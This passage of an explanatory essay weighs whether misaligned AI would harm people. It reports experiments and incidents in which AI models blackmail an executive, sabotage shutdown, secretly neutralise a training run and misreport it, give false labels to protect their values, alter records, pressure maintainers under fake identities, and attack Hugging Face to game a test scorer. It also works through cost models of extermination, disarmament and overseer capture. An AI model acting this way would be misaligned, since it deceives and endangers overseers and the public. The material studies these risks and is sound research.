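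Clark extends the argument to AIs that care about people. An AI whose goal requires humans to flourish cannot achieve it by destroying them. He warns that similar-sounding goals lack this protection. An AI that aims to eliminate human suffering could do so by killing everyone, and one that aims to raise the total on a smile counter could use machines to produce the smiles. But even a goal that requires people to flourish doesn't necessarily require them to stay in charge.

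The people who hold the veto are a small subset of those whose welfare the goal covers. Suppose the AI adds up everyone's welfare equally. Clark's 20,000 overseers make up about 2.5 people in every million, so ruining all their lives would reduce the total by about 2.5 millionths. If capturing them (by manipulating their judgement, for instance) improved the AI's prospects by one thousandth of the total, the gain would be 400 times the loss. Clark's threshold is that the welfare loss deters capture only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that capture would recover.

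The threshold is easier to meet in small communities. If 200 residents of a town of 10,000 oversee an AI that serves only the town, they make up 2% of the people it cares about, and harming them could outweigh a gain of up to 2%. At the scale of humanity, the same reasoning gives an AI that would never want everyone dead a reason to act against only its overseers. Clark says that such an AI could still plan to seize control for people's own good.

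The result depends on how the goal counts welfare. It fails if the goal forbids manipulating or harming even one person, whatever the benefit to others, or if people lose welfare by living under a power they can't control, since capturing the overseers would then harm the whole population. Clark calculates the threshold for an AI that could improve human welfare enormously, and a less capable AI would have less to gain from escaping oversight. His headcount is also an assumption, though he points out that a figure ten times larger would not change the conclusion. Clark does not present the paper as peer reviewed. He revised it through 45 rounds of criticism by panels of AI models, and he considers their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent human experts.

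### When an AI would want to keep the switch

All of this applies to an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention only as interference. Clark makes an exception for an AI that is uncertain what its goal should be and treats people as a source of information about it. He takes this exception from the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

For example, an AI might be considering a plan with a 60% chance of being worth 10 by the standard it is trying to meet and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone, and a person who knows whether the plan is good or bad stops it only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI therefore has a reason of its own to let people stop it.

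The advantage depends on the person's judgement. If the person decides wrongly 40% of the time, the AI's expected payoff from leaving the switch alone is only 2, no more than it would get by ignoring the person. An AI that is wrongly confident in its plan, or that can get the same information elsewhere, also has less reason to defer. Clark adds that an AI can be certain of its goal and still value oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes. As it becomes more competent, it may expect them to catch fewer.

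Clark conjectures that AIs will normally have settled goals, because current training methods do not explicitly represent a goal as something the AI is uncertain about. He concedes that the evidence from existing systems is mixed and currently runs against him. When he gave eight current models the premises of his argument, six derived the incentive in most of their answers. This shows that the reasoning is easy to find, but it does not show that any system would act on it.

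### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

Saklakov and Clark start with an AI that already has a lasting goal. A broader claim is that most goals an AI might have would lead it to avoid shutdown. The best-known mathematical support for this claim comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define power roughly as the average ability to achieve many different goals, and prove that in certain kinds of environment, keeping more options open is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards.

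For example, an AI might be able to stay for ever in any of three places: room A, room B or a shutdown state. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the other four favour staying on. With 99 rooms, shutdown would get the highest reward only one time in a hundred. Saklakov overstates the theorems by describing them as covering almost all reward functions. Clark correctly says "most" and stresses that the result depends on symmetries in the environment.

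Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems and the informal arguments don't establish what predictions of catastrophe need. He separates three claims that other writers often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

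Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Very few people who want some power want to rule the world. Evidence for the first claim therefore falls well short of establishing the third.

He has three objections to the theorems in particular. The first is that they mainly support the claim that an AI already trying to disempower people would resist shutdown, rather than the claim that it would try to disempower them in the first place.

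Thorstad's next objection uses an imaginary environment called Dreamland, where engineers have replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can enter but never leave. Because there are so many of these states, the same counting method implies that most reward functions would lead the AI to enter them permanently. If that is right, there is an easy way to make AIs harmless. But if a sensible AI would treat all those states as much the same, counting them is a poor guide to what it would do, in Dreamland or in the original environment.

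His last objection is that the number of possible goals is little evidence of how an actual agent got its goals. A person may assign a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that the person came close to having them. Training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that such an AI would be biased only towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He does not find that it would be more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would not stockpile resources first, because that would delay the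 delivery.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. In Saklakov's notation, *C* may be too high. Gallow also rejects the reply that a superintelligence could do anything with little downside. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about the AI's desires. He is right about downsides such as boredom or lost leisure. But wasted resources and the risk of failure are downsides for any AI if they set back its goal, and greater ability generally reduces both.

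Two other papers question individual steps of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that a rational agent has no obligation to preserve its goal. If so, an AI might not resist people who wanted to change its goal, though it could still resist people who wanted to switch it off. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts do not support its conclusions about the danger from AI. Saklakov avoids this problem by assuming that the AI maximises expected reward, but real systems may not behave that way.

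### What survives the objections

Clark replies to Gallow that his own argument doesn't depend on random goals. If a goal requires the AI to keep running, shutdown sets back that goal, however common or rare such goals are. This reply works, but it doesn't show how often real AIs will have such goals, because Clark considers only goals that need continued operation. Neither does Saklakov's argument, which assumes a steady reward that stops at shutdown. Gallow's method can't show it either, because developers don't choose goals at random. They may train AIs to carry out long projects, which would make the incentive to avoid shutdown more common, and they may succeed in training them to care about people or accept correction.

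Thorstad's bank example concerns an agent who places a positive value *v* on other people and so has reasons not to harm them. The example therefore bears on whether future AIs will be indifferent to people. It does not show that an indifferent AI would hold back, since such an AI has no regard for people to restrain it. Thorstad doubts that developers would produce AIs so badly misaligned. He reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, but this one counts against the idea that developers can only give an AI a crude goal with no understanding of its limits.

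Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to cause human extinction. They compare it to states, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care somewhat about people elsewhere. States also hold back because wars are costly and foreign populations are useful. An indifferent AI would not share that concern for people but might have the same practical reasons for restraint. It would lose those reasons if it became strong and self-sufficient enough.

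Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he warns that the claim may predict little, because one can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. One likely reason is that such power would serve almost any goal, so its value depends less on which goal the AI has. Saklakov's assumption of certain success is also closest to true for these agents. A weaker AI would have to consider which people stand in its way, what it needs from them and whether it would survive a failed attempt to remove them.

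## What current AI systems do to people who stand in their way

Researchers can give an existing AI system a goal, put a person in its way and watch what it does. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. Since then, AI agents have also acted against real people, though nobody intended them to. These cases provide some evidence about how AIs treat people who obstruct them, but much less about how they would treat everyone else.

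### The blackmail experiments

The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it, and also found compromising information about that executive. They varied whether the model's instructions gave it an explicit goal, such as serving American interests, and whether it faced replacement. They deliberately removed less harmful options, but the models could always do nothing and accept the outcome.

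Most of the AI models tested resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that frontier models also took harmful actions in a more extreme scenario, where an executive would die if the model cancelled an emergency alert.

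The model blackmailed one person, the executive, over a decision that only the executive seemed able to reverse. The blackmail did not harm other employees of the fictional company, but threatening them would have achieved nothing.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. This is some evidence against the objection that the models were playing a part in an obvious piece of fiction, but what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behaviour.

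Another complication is that a blackmail rate combines two different things. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate them as follows:

Harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

Jaipersaud and Creager tested one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in a simulated mailbox and found that its low rates of harm came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, not from refusals. Such rates understate how often a model chooses harm when it faces the choice. Suppose two models each take the harmful action in 10 runs out of 100. The first reaches a decision every time and refuses in the other 90 runs. The second reaches a decision in only 20 runs, perhaps because it doesn't find the relevant emails in the rest, so it chooses harm half the time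 it faces the choice.

The researchers also asked the model to choose between losing a goal and doing harm, for many pairs of goals and harms. It was more likely to choose harm the more important it rated the goal, and less likely the more severe it rated the harm. These two ratings explained over half of the variation in the choices held back for testing. The goals borrowed from earlier safety experiments fell near the middle of the importance scale, so a more important goal would have made this model more willing to do harm. The result fits the comparison of *b* and *v* introduced earlier, at least for this model, because the severity of the harm counted against the action but could be outweighed by the importance of the goal.

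### Why newer models score better

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's test. Anthropic considered two explanations for the earlier models' behaviour. Either later training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, or the models had learned it from their initial training text and later training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely correct. Most of its safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model did not use tools or act on its own.

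Anthropic blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving, in a post on X quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. If that is right, the blackmail is weaker evidence for the theoretical argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to remove people who obstruct it, because the models may have been repeating a familiar story instead of working out what their goal required. The explanation makes no difference to the executive's position, but it matters for future systems. Better training data could remove an imitated habit, but an AI that reasons carefully from its goal might arrive at the same plan without having read any such stories.

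Anthropic's training experiments suggest that teaching a model to refuse in one scenario is not enough to prevent misaligned behaviour. Training on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting those examples to include the model's reasoning about its values reduced the rate to 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement.

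A model can also do well on the blackmail test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but in situations far from those it had trained on, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose catastrophic action on its own.

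Results from outside Anthropic vary widely between models, and even for one model in the same scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found in a small replication that models from several companies refused to blackmail when prompted in the standard way. *TrustMI* (2026) reran the 2025 scenarios on six open models. Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs when it had an explicit goal and faced replacement, while the other five models never did. *TrustMI* then adjusted Qwen's internal workings to change how far it trusted its user, and its rate ranged from 8% to 92%.

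### Other ways of dealing with an obstructor

Some models disable the software meant to shut them down but do not attack the person who decided to use it. In an experiment by the research group Palisade, models solving a series of maths problems were warned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown about 90% of the time, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Models resisted more when they learned that nobody would ever run them again.

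Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in models from 2026. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project that would train a model to lose certain internal representations. Gemini had objected that the training would prevent the model from saying it withdrew its consent. The project lead, Maya, overruled Gemini and restricted where it could post. Gemini reasoned that the team would probably restart the run if it was cancelled openly, so it secretly changed the run so that the training had no real effect, then reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when Maya asked directly.

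Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models never did, although many of them blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. Gemini didn't threaten or harm Maya, who was the obstructor in this scenario. It took away her control over the result by deceiving her, and the deception also misled colleagues who hadn't obstructed it.

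Claude models sometimes deceived their developers for a similar reason. The researchers asked them to label records in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt warned that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label 85.6% of the time. The figure fell to 16.7% when the researchers reversed the consequence. The model was protecting behaviour it approved of from people who might change it, and it did so only by giving false labels.

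In another simulation, some AI agents put investors at risk of losing out because they obeyed their user, not because the investors were in their way. A startup founder, Marcus, asked the AI agent on his laptop to help close his company, whose files showed that he had paid himself $35,000 without the investors' knowledge. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in a way that could hide the evidence in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In at least one other run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors after Marcus had told it to stop.

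In that run, the model acted against one person to protect others, which is hard to reconcile with hostility towards people in general. The run also shows that an AI can treat someone as an obstacle for moral reasons, and the AI could be wrong about who deserves such treatment. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and often tailored scenarios to particular models. Their results show that models do behave in these ways, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

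### Two people who maintained software

The closest real counterpart to the blackmail scenario involved matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. An autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and a human maintainer rejected it. Lynch and colleagues describe how the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. The agent targeted him because he had blocked it, and their account mentions no other targets.

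In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 attempts at a hacking exercise with seven models. It gave them internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet across 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

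In the most serious incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, where a maintainer had to approve the change. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says several attempts nearly succeeded.

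AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. The maintainer mattered because he could accept or reject the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. It approached them because they could be useful, though they hadn't refused it anything. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the software's users could also have been at risk without the agent contacting them.

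This complicates the ant answer, because an AI may also harm people who don't obstruct it if their accounts, computers or trust could help it reach its goal.

AISI attributes part of the behaviour to its own test. Faulty instructions sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but it also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed on how well the agent understood that its targets were real.

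### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

The largest incident did not target any individual. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of many agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

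Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They could already produce answers that the scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them get past this check. The check did not exist, so they could have submitted their answers without that information.

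The investigators used AI to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
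| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this classification in detail. None of the listed reasons involves a grievance against Hugging Face or its staff. The company's defences did obstruct the agents, for example by rejecting some as bots and restricting access to certain datasets. But the agents targeted the company because they thought it held something useful, and the people who ran or relied on its systems bore the consequences.

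Some agents held back. One found it could send email from a system the group had broken into, and asked the other agents for consent to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the plan because it would manipulate someone outside the test, and the first agent complied. A different agent refused to join the attack, and one took part but decided not to restart or delete the company's machines. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting humans, but none did.

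Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. Several reasoned that their own chances of passing were already close to zero. This fits the claim that survival is an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only while it serves another goal. But their assigned tasks gave them no reason to help other agents, so we cannot fully predict from a model's instructions what it will pursue or whom it will treat as an obstacle.

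### How far the evidence reaches

In the blackmail experiments, each model faced one person who obstructed it and had one obvious way to stop that person. The models had no means of harming everyone else and nothing to gain by it. In the earlier notation, *b* was positive for the executive and roughly zero for the other employees. Both an indifferent AI and one that cared about the other employees would have left them alone, so the fact that the models didn't try to harm them isn't evidence of restraint.

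To test whether a model gives weight to bystanders, researchers would need a scenario in which harming them was useful. For example, a model might be able to stop an executive either by locking one account, which takes an hour, or by cutting off the building's heating in winter, which takes a minute. If the model kept choosing the slower method even as the delay did more damage to its goal, that would be some evidence that it gave weight to the other people in the building. Even then, the model might have chosen it only because it was less likely to attract attention.

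The real incidents come closer to such a test because they involved people outside the task. Agents put some of those people at risk when it seemed useful, and occasionally held back. The reports contain no evidence that any agent wanted to harm people as an end in itself. But an indifferent AI wouldn't want that either, so this doesn't show that people would be safe from a more powerful system.

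The agents also had far less power than the AI that the larger question assumes. They could send messages, write code and break into some computers, but they could not have killed large numbers of people or kept a power grid running afterwards. One maintainer could block the most serious attempt at AISI by refusing to approve it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the Hugging Face agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. An agent has a reason to deceive or pressure a person whose approval it needs, but it would no longer need to do either if it could act without anyone's approval.

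## Whether harmless people count as future threats

The executives and maintainers in those cases could block an AI immediately. Most people can't, so an AI that removed only the people obstructing it would leave them alone. The main argument that an AI would exterminate humanity instead is that anyone left alive and free might later resist it or help build another AI capable of defeating it.

### The argument from rivals

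Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* (2023) that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stops them. They might have no chance against the first one on their own, but the second could be a serious problem for it. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart for materials than to secure all its infrastructure against whatever they build next. He adds in a footnote that killing people would also be much easier than monitoring them, because the monitoring would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while people were trying to subvert it.

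Soares offers possible competition from humans as an additional reason for an AI to kill everyone, since he thinks an indifferent AI would do so anyway in its pursuit of resources. But the competition argument could apply even to an AI that had no use for the Earth's surface.

The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) give a later version of the argument, in which a rival superintelligence might destroy the AI or force it to share the universe's resources. The AI doesn't control when a rival will appear, so a young AI might have to act before it is ready. It could permanently remove humanity's ability to create powerful AIs, or become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. The second option may be impossible if some attacks always take substantial resources to defend against. Neither option requires killing everyone, so this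 version makes a weaker claim than Soares's post.

According to the same resources, a coalition of AIs would have the same reason as a single AI to prevent newcomers. This is their reply to people who hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. If five AIs share everything equally, each has 20%, and admitting a sixth on equal terms would reduce that to about 17%. In an older online comment, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that AIs making deals could gain most from the smallest coalition able to win, and doubted that ordinary humans would belong to it.

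Excluded people would lose their share of resources and their say in the future, but excluding them would not by itself give the members a reason to kill them. Five AIs could also share the work of guarding people. Unlike a single AI in control of everything, though, each would have to worry that another member might lend people computers or weapons to shift the balance of power.

How much of a threat a rival poses to an AI depends on the AI's head start. Suppose the AI's computing power doubles every three months. A rival that starts from the same level two years later and grows at the same rate will always have 1/256 as much. The rival could not match the AI's computing power, but it could still do damage if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. One commenter on Soares's post argued that a superintelligence would have more to fear from the successors it builds itself, since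 it would be far better than humans at building them. Another replied that it could have both problems at once, which is true, but the threat from human-built rivals shrinks as the AI's lead grows.

### Recognising a future obstructor

An AI that wanted to kill only future obstructors would have to predict who they were. Suppose 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people would one day help build a rival, and the AI could classify anyone with 99% accuracy. It would identify 9,900 of them, miss the other 100, and wrongly identify about 80 million harmless people, or roughly 8,000 for each real obstructor it found. If it killed everyone it had identified, it would kill about 1% of humanity and give the families of 80 million harmless people a reason to oppose it, while the 100 people it missed could still help build a rival.

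People's abilities are easier to observe than their intentions. For example, few people today know how to train the most advanced AI models, and an AI could identify most of them from their jobs and publications. But others can learn, so a list of these people would soon be out of date. In 50 years, most people with the necessary skills would be those who are now children or not yet born. Because a surviving population could keep producing engineers, an AI that wanted to end the threat permanently would have a reason to kill everyone, not only the few thousand current specialists.

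The same point also favours the different plan of controlling the chips. Nobody can build a superintelligence without a great deal of computing power, whatever their intentions, so an AI that controlled the chips would not need to predict anyone's behaviour.

### Guarding people or disarming them

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us*. He agreed that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially if the AI was weak, but he considered the benefit negligible for a very powerful AI. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

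This estimate depends on how far the AI has already expanded. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's present resources at $100 a year, which would not pay for a single guard. If guarding each person cost $1,000 a year, guarding everyone would cost $8 trillion. For that to be a trillionth of the AI's economy, the economy would have to be about 80 billion times the size of today's. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so such an economy is physically conceivable, but an AI would not have it on the day it took over.

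Another commenter replied to the footnote about monitoring that several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little energy compared with the human body. The commenter added that these police could also look after people's housing and run the local infrastructure, and that they would be copies of systems the AI already used everywhere else.

A human body uses about 100 watts and its brain about 20, so five guards as efficient as a brain would use as much power as the person they watched. Five guards for everyone alive would need about 800 gigawatts, or some 4% of humanity's present energy use, not counting any robots. A single advanced AI chip today uses several hundred watts, so the estimate is plausible only for an AI with much better hardware, though it would not need to have expanded beyond the Earth.

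An AI could also guard equipment instead of people. One commenter argued that it could easily seize all the advanced chips, and that fear of a rival would lead it to kill everyone only in a very narrow range of cases. Chip factories are large, few and dependent on specialised suppliers, so watching them would take far less effort than watching 8 billion people. People might hide some chips, and better algorithms might let them do more with what they had. The AI would therefore have to keep searching, but a small hidden cluster would matter less as the AI's lead grew.

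The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and any that an AI failed to disable could destroy its data centres. Biological laboratories are harder to find than missile silos, but a disease can't infect a computer, so an AI that no longer needed human workers could largely ignore the laboratories unless people used them to make something that damaged its equipment.

The most thorough form of disarmament would kill many people. A commenter on Soares's post also suggested that destroying all human technology would be easier than killing everyone, because 8 billion people living like cavemen could not build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter acknowledged, however, that most people rely on global supply chains to stay alive. The number of deaths would depend on how selectively the AI removed technology, since people lived without advanced chips until recently but could not all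 survive without power stations, fertiliser and transport.

### When extermination would be cheaper

Suppose that the only alternative to extermination is guarding everyone indefinitely. For an indifferent AI, extermination is cheaper if:

E + R < (W + F) / (1 − g)

- *E* is the one-off cost of killing everyone.
- *R* is the expected loss from retaliation, which is the chance of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do.
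- *W* is the yearly cost of watching and guarding people.
- *F* is the expected yearly loss from failures of guarding.
- *g* is the discount factor used in the shutdown model, applied here to years.

The numbers below are invented. Each AI expects to achieve 1,000 units of its goal if people cause it no trouble. With *g* at 0.99, a loss that recurs every year counts 100 times as much as the same loss suffered once.

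| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of guarding (*W*) | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Yearly loss from failures (*F*) | 1% × 300 = 3 | 1 in a million × 10 = 0.00001 |
| Total cost of guarding | 500 | 0.011 |
| Cost of killing everyone (*E*) | 50 | 0.001 |
| Loss from retaliation (*R*) | 20% × 1,000 = 200 | 1 in 10,000 × 10 = 0.001 |
| Total cost of extermination | 250 | 0.002 |

Killing everyone saves the weak AI 250 units, a quarter of its total, but saves the strong AI only 0.009 units, or nine millionths of its total. Christiano's reply therefore shows that the strong AI would gain so little from killing people that almost any reason to keep them alive could outweigh it, while the weak AI would need a much stronger reason. The reply does not show that a strong AI would spare people if it were completely indifferent to them.

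Under different assumptions, extermination can be a bad choice even for the weak AI. If it expects to become strong within five years, it has to spend heavily on guarding people only until then, about 25 units in total, which is a tenth of what it would spend on extermination. If it still needs people to keep its power stations and factories running, and would lose 4 units a year without them, the total loss from extermination rises from 250 units to 650, more than it would spend on guarding them indefinitely.

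Disarming people might also leave the AI with a smaller expected loss than killing them. Suppose the weak AI loses 40 units by seizing chips and weapons, faces a 10% chance of retaliation that would make it lose everything, and loses another 50 units to later guarding and failures. Its expected loss is 190 units, less than from extermination. But if trying to seize weapons is as likely to provoke retaliation as trying to kill everyone, the expected loss rises to 290 units, more than from extermination. An AI's choice would therefore depend heavily on whether it could disable nuclear weapons before anyone could use them.

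### Why a weaker AI may be more dangerous

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) also predicts that less powerful AIs would kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning otherwise. An AI that had taken over without gaining complete dominance might kill most people to improve its chances of staying in power. If many rogue AIs exist, it is also more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. However, according to the paper, an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies during a transition.

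Christiano describes two ways a weak AI might end up killing many people. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat. Or it might kill them because it has no other reliable way to make sure they are harmless. Even a powerful AI could behave like a weak one if it were in conflict with another AI of similar strength, because a small advantage could then decide the outcome.

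But an AI can be too weak to gain from extermination. A commenter discussing *Stuxnet, not Skynet* says that the hard part of killing humanity at present is automating the economy, not the killing. Until the economy is automated, the AI has Clark's reason not to destroy the people it depends on. One reply is that people will happily help with the automation, which would remove that protection.

The danger would then be greatest at an intermediate stage, when the AI no longer needs people but can't yet guard or disarm them easily. The length of that stage matters as much as how strong the AI eventually becomes. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano does, and he suspects this is their main disagreement. If Soares is right about how easy it is, the stage may be short, which weakens his argument about rivals, although it could still be long enough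 for a deadly attack.

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* argued that the first AI to attempt extermination may be too weak to succeed, so humanity may already have survived one attempt by the time an all-powerful AI exists. People would then be more alert, which would make them harder for the next AI to guard and more likely to retaliate against it.

### Would resistance lead to few deaths or to extinction?

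Human resistance could change how many people die, as well as make the AI's goal harder to achieve. Some people expect either few deaths or extinction, with little chance of anything in between, because humans who saw their world being destroyed would fight. Most people would survive if humans won early, but if they lost, the AI would exterminate humanity to end the threat. On this view, an AI is unlikely to kill billions as a side effect of its industry and spare the rest, because the fight would start long before the oceans boiled.

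Supporters of this view also argue that defences tend to hold and then collapse. Hospitals limit deaths in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Supporters draw a comparison with airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a few kill about half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles does so. Similarly, supporters argue, only a narrow range of AI capabilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

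The comparison with an air crash fits an attack that reaches everyone at once, such as the simultaneous release of many engineered diseases. It fits other attacks less well, because passengers are all in one place and hit the ground together, while people live on different continents, with different food supplies and different chances of hiding. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, an intermediate toll that is rare in air crashes. Genocides have often left survivors too, sometimes only because another army defeated the killers, and there might be no such army after a takeover.

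An AI can also stop killing before everyone is dead. The Allies stopped bombing Germany and Japan after those countries surrendered, although many of their people were still alive and might have fought again. They occupied and disarmed both countries. An AI that could do the same would have less reason to keep killing after organised resistance ended, even if it had already killed a large share of the population.

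The claim that intermediate outcomes are a narrow target also depends on how likely each capability and intention is, not on how many can be imagined. Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals applies here too. If the most likely AI can destroy cities but can't find every survivor, intermediate outcomes could be common even though they occupy a small part of the range of possibilities.

The argument is more convincing when survivors can still do damage. An AI that had killed billions of people but left the rest with missiles and chip factories would have good reason to see them as a threat. Survivors who had lost their weapons and industry might hate the AI just as much but be unable to harm it.

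People also can't resist a takeover they haven't noticed. If the AI concealed its plans until people could no longer interfere, there might be no fight. The number of deaths would then depend mainly on what the AI did with the land, water and air that people need.

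## Deaths from resource use and habitat loss

An AI could kill everyone without fighting anyone, by spoiling or using up what people need to stay alive. The argument has four steps.

1. Energy and matter help with most goals, and having more usually helps more.
2. So the AI expands its industry for as long as the expansion serves its goal.
3. At some size, that industry overheats the Earth, blocks its sunlight or consumes its living things.
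4. Unless the AI acts to keep people alive, they die.

An AI that took the resources people need, or made their habitat unlivable, would kill them whether or not they obstructed it. Someone who has never heard of the AI needs the same crops and tolerable temperatures as the engineer who could switch it off. The ants in Hawking's analogy die this way. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their book, he and Yudkowsky call this the most likely result of rushing to build AI that is smarter than humans.

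An AI made of software would need material resources too, because software runs on physical machines. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this need to human mining. Humans evolved no particular desire for what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pits because so many of the things they want contain metal.

### Whether an AI would stop at enough

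Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives several reasons to doubt that an AI would be satisfied with a small amount of energy and leave the rest alone. One is commercial pressure. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that built it would call it a failure and build another.

Another reason is that training on hard problems rewards persistence. OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which the target program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a mistake in OpenAI's test setup, and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. This shows persistence in finishing a task, which is different from seeking more after the task is done.

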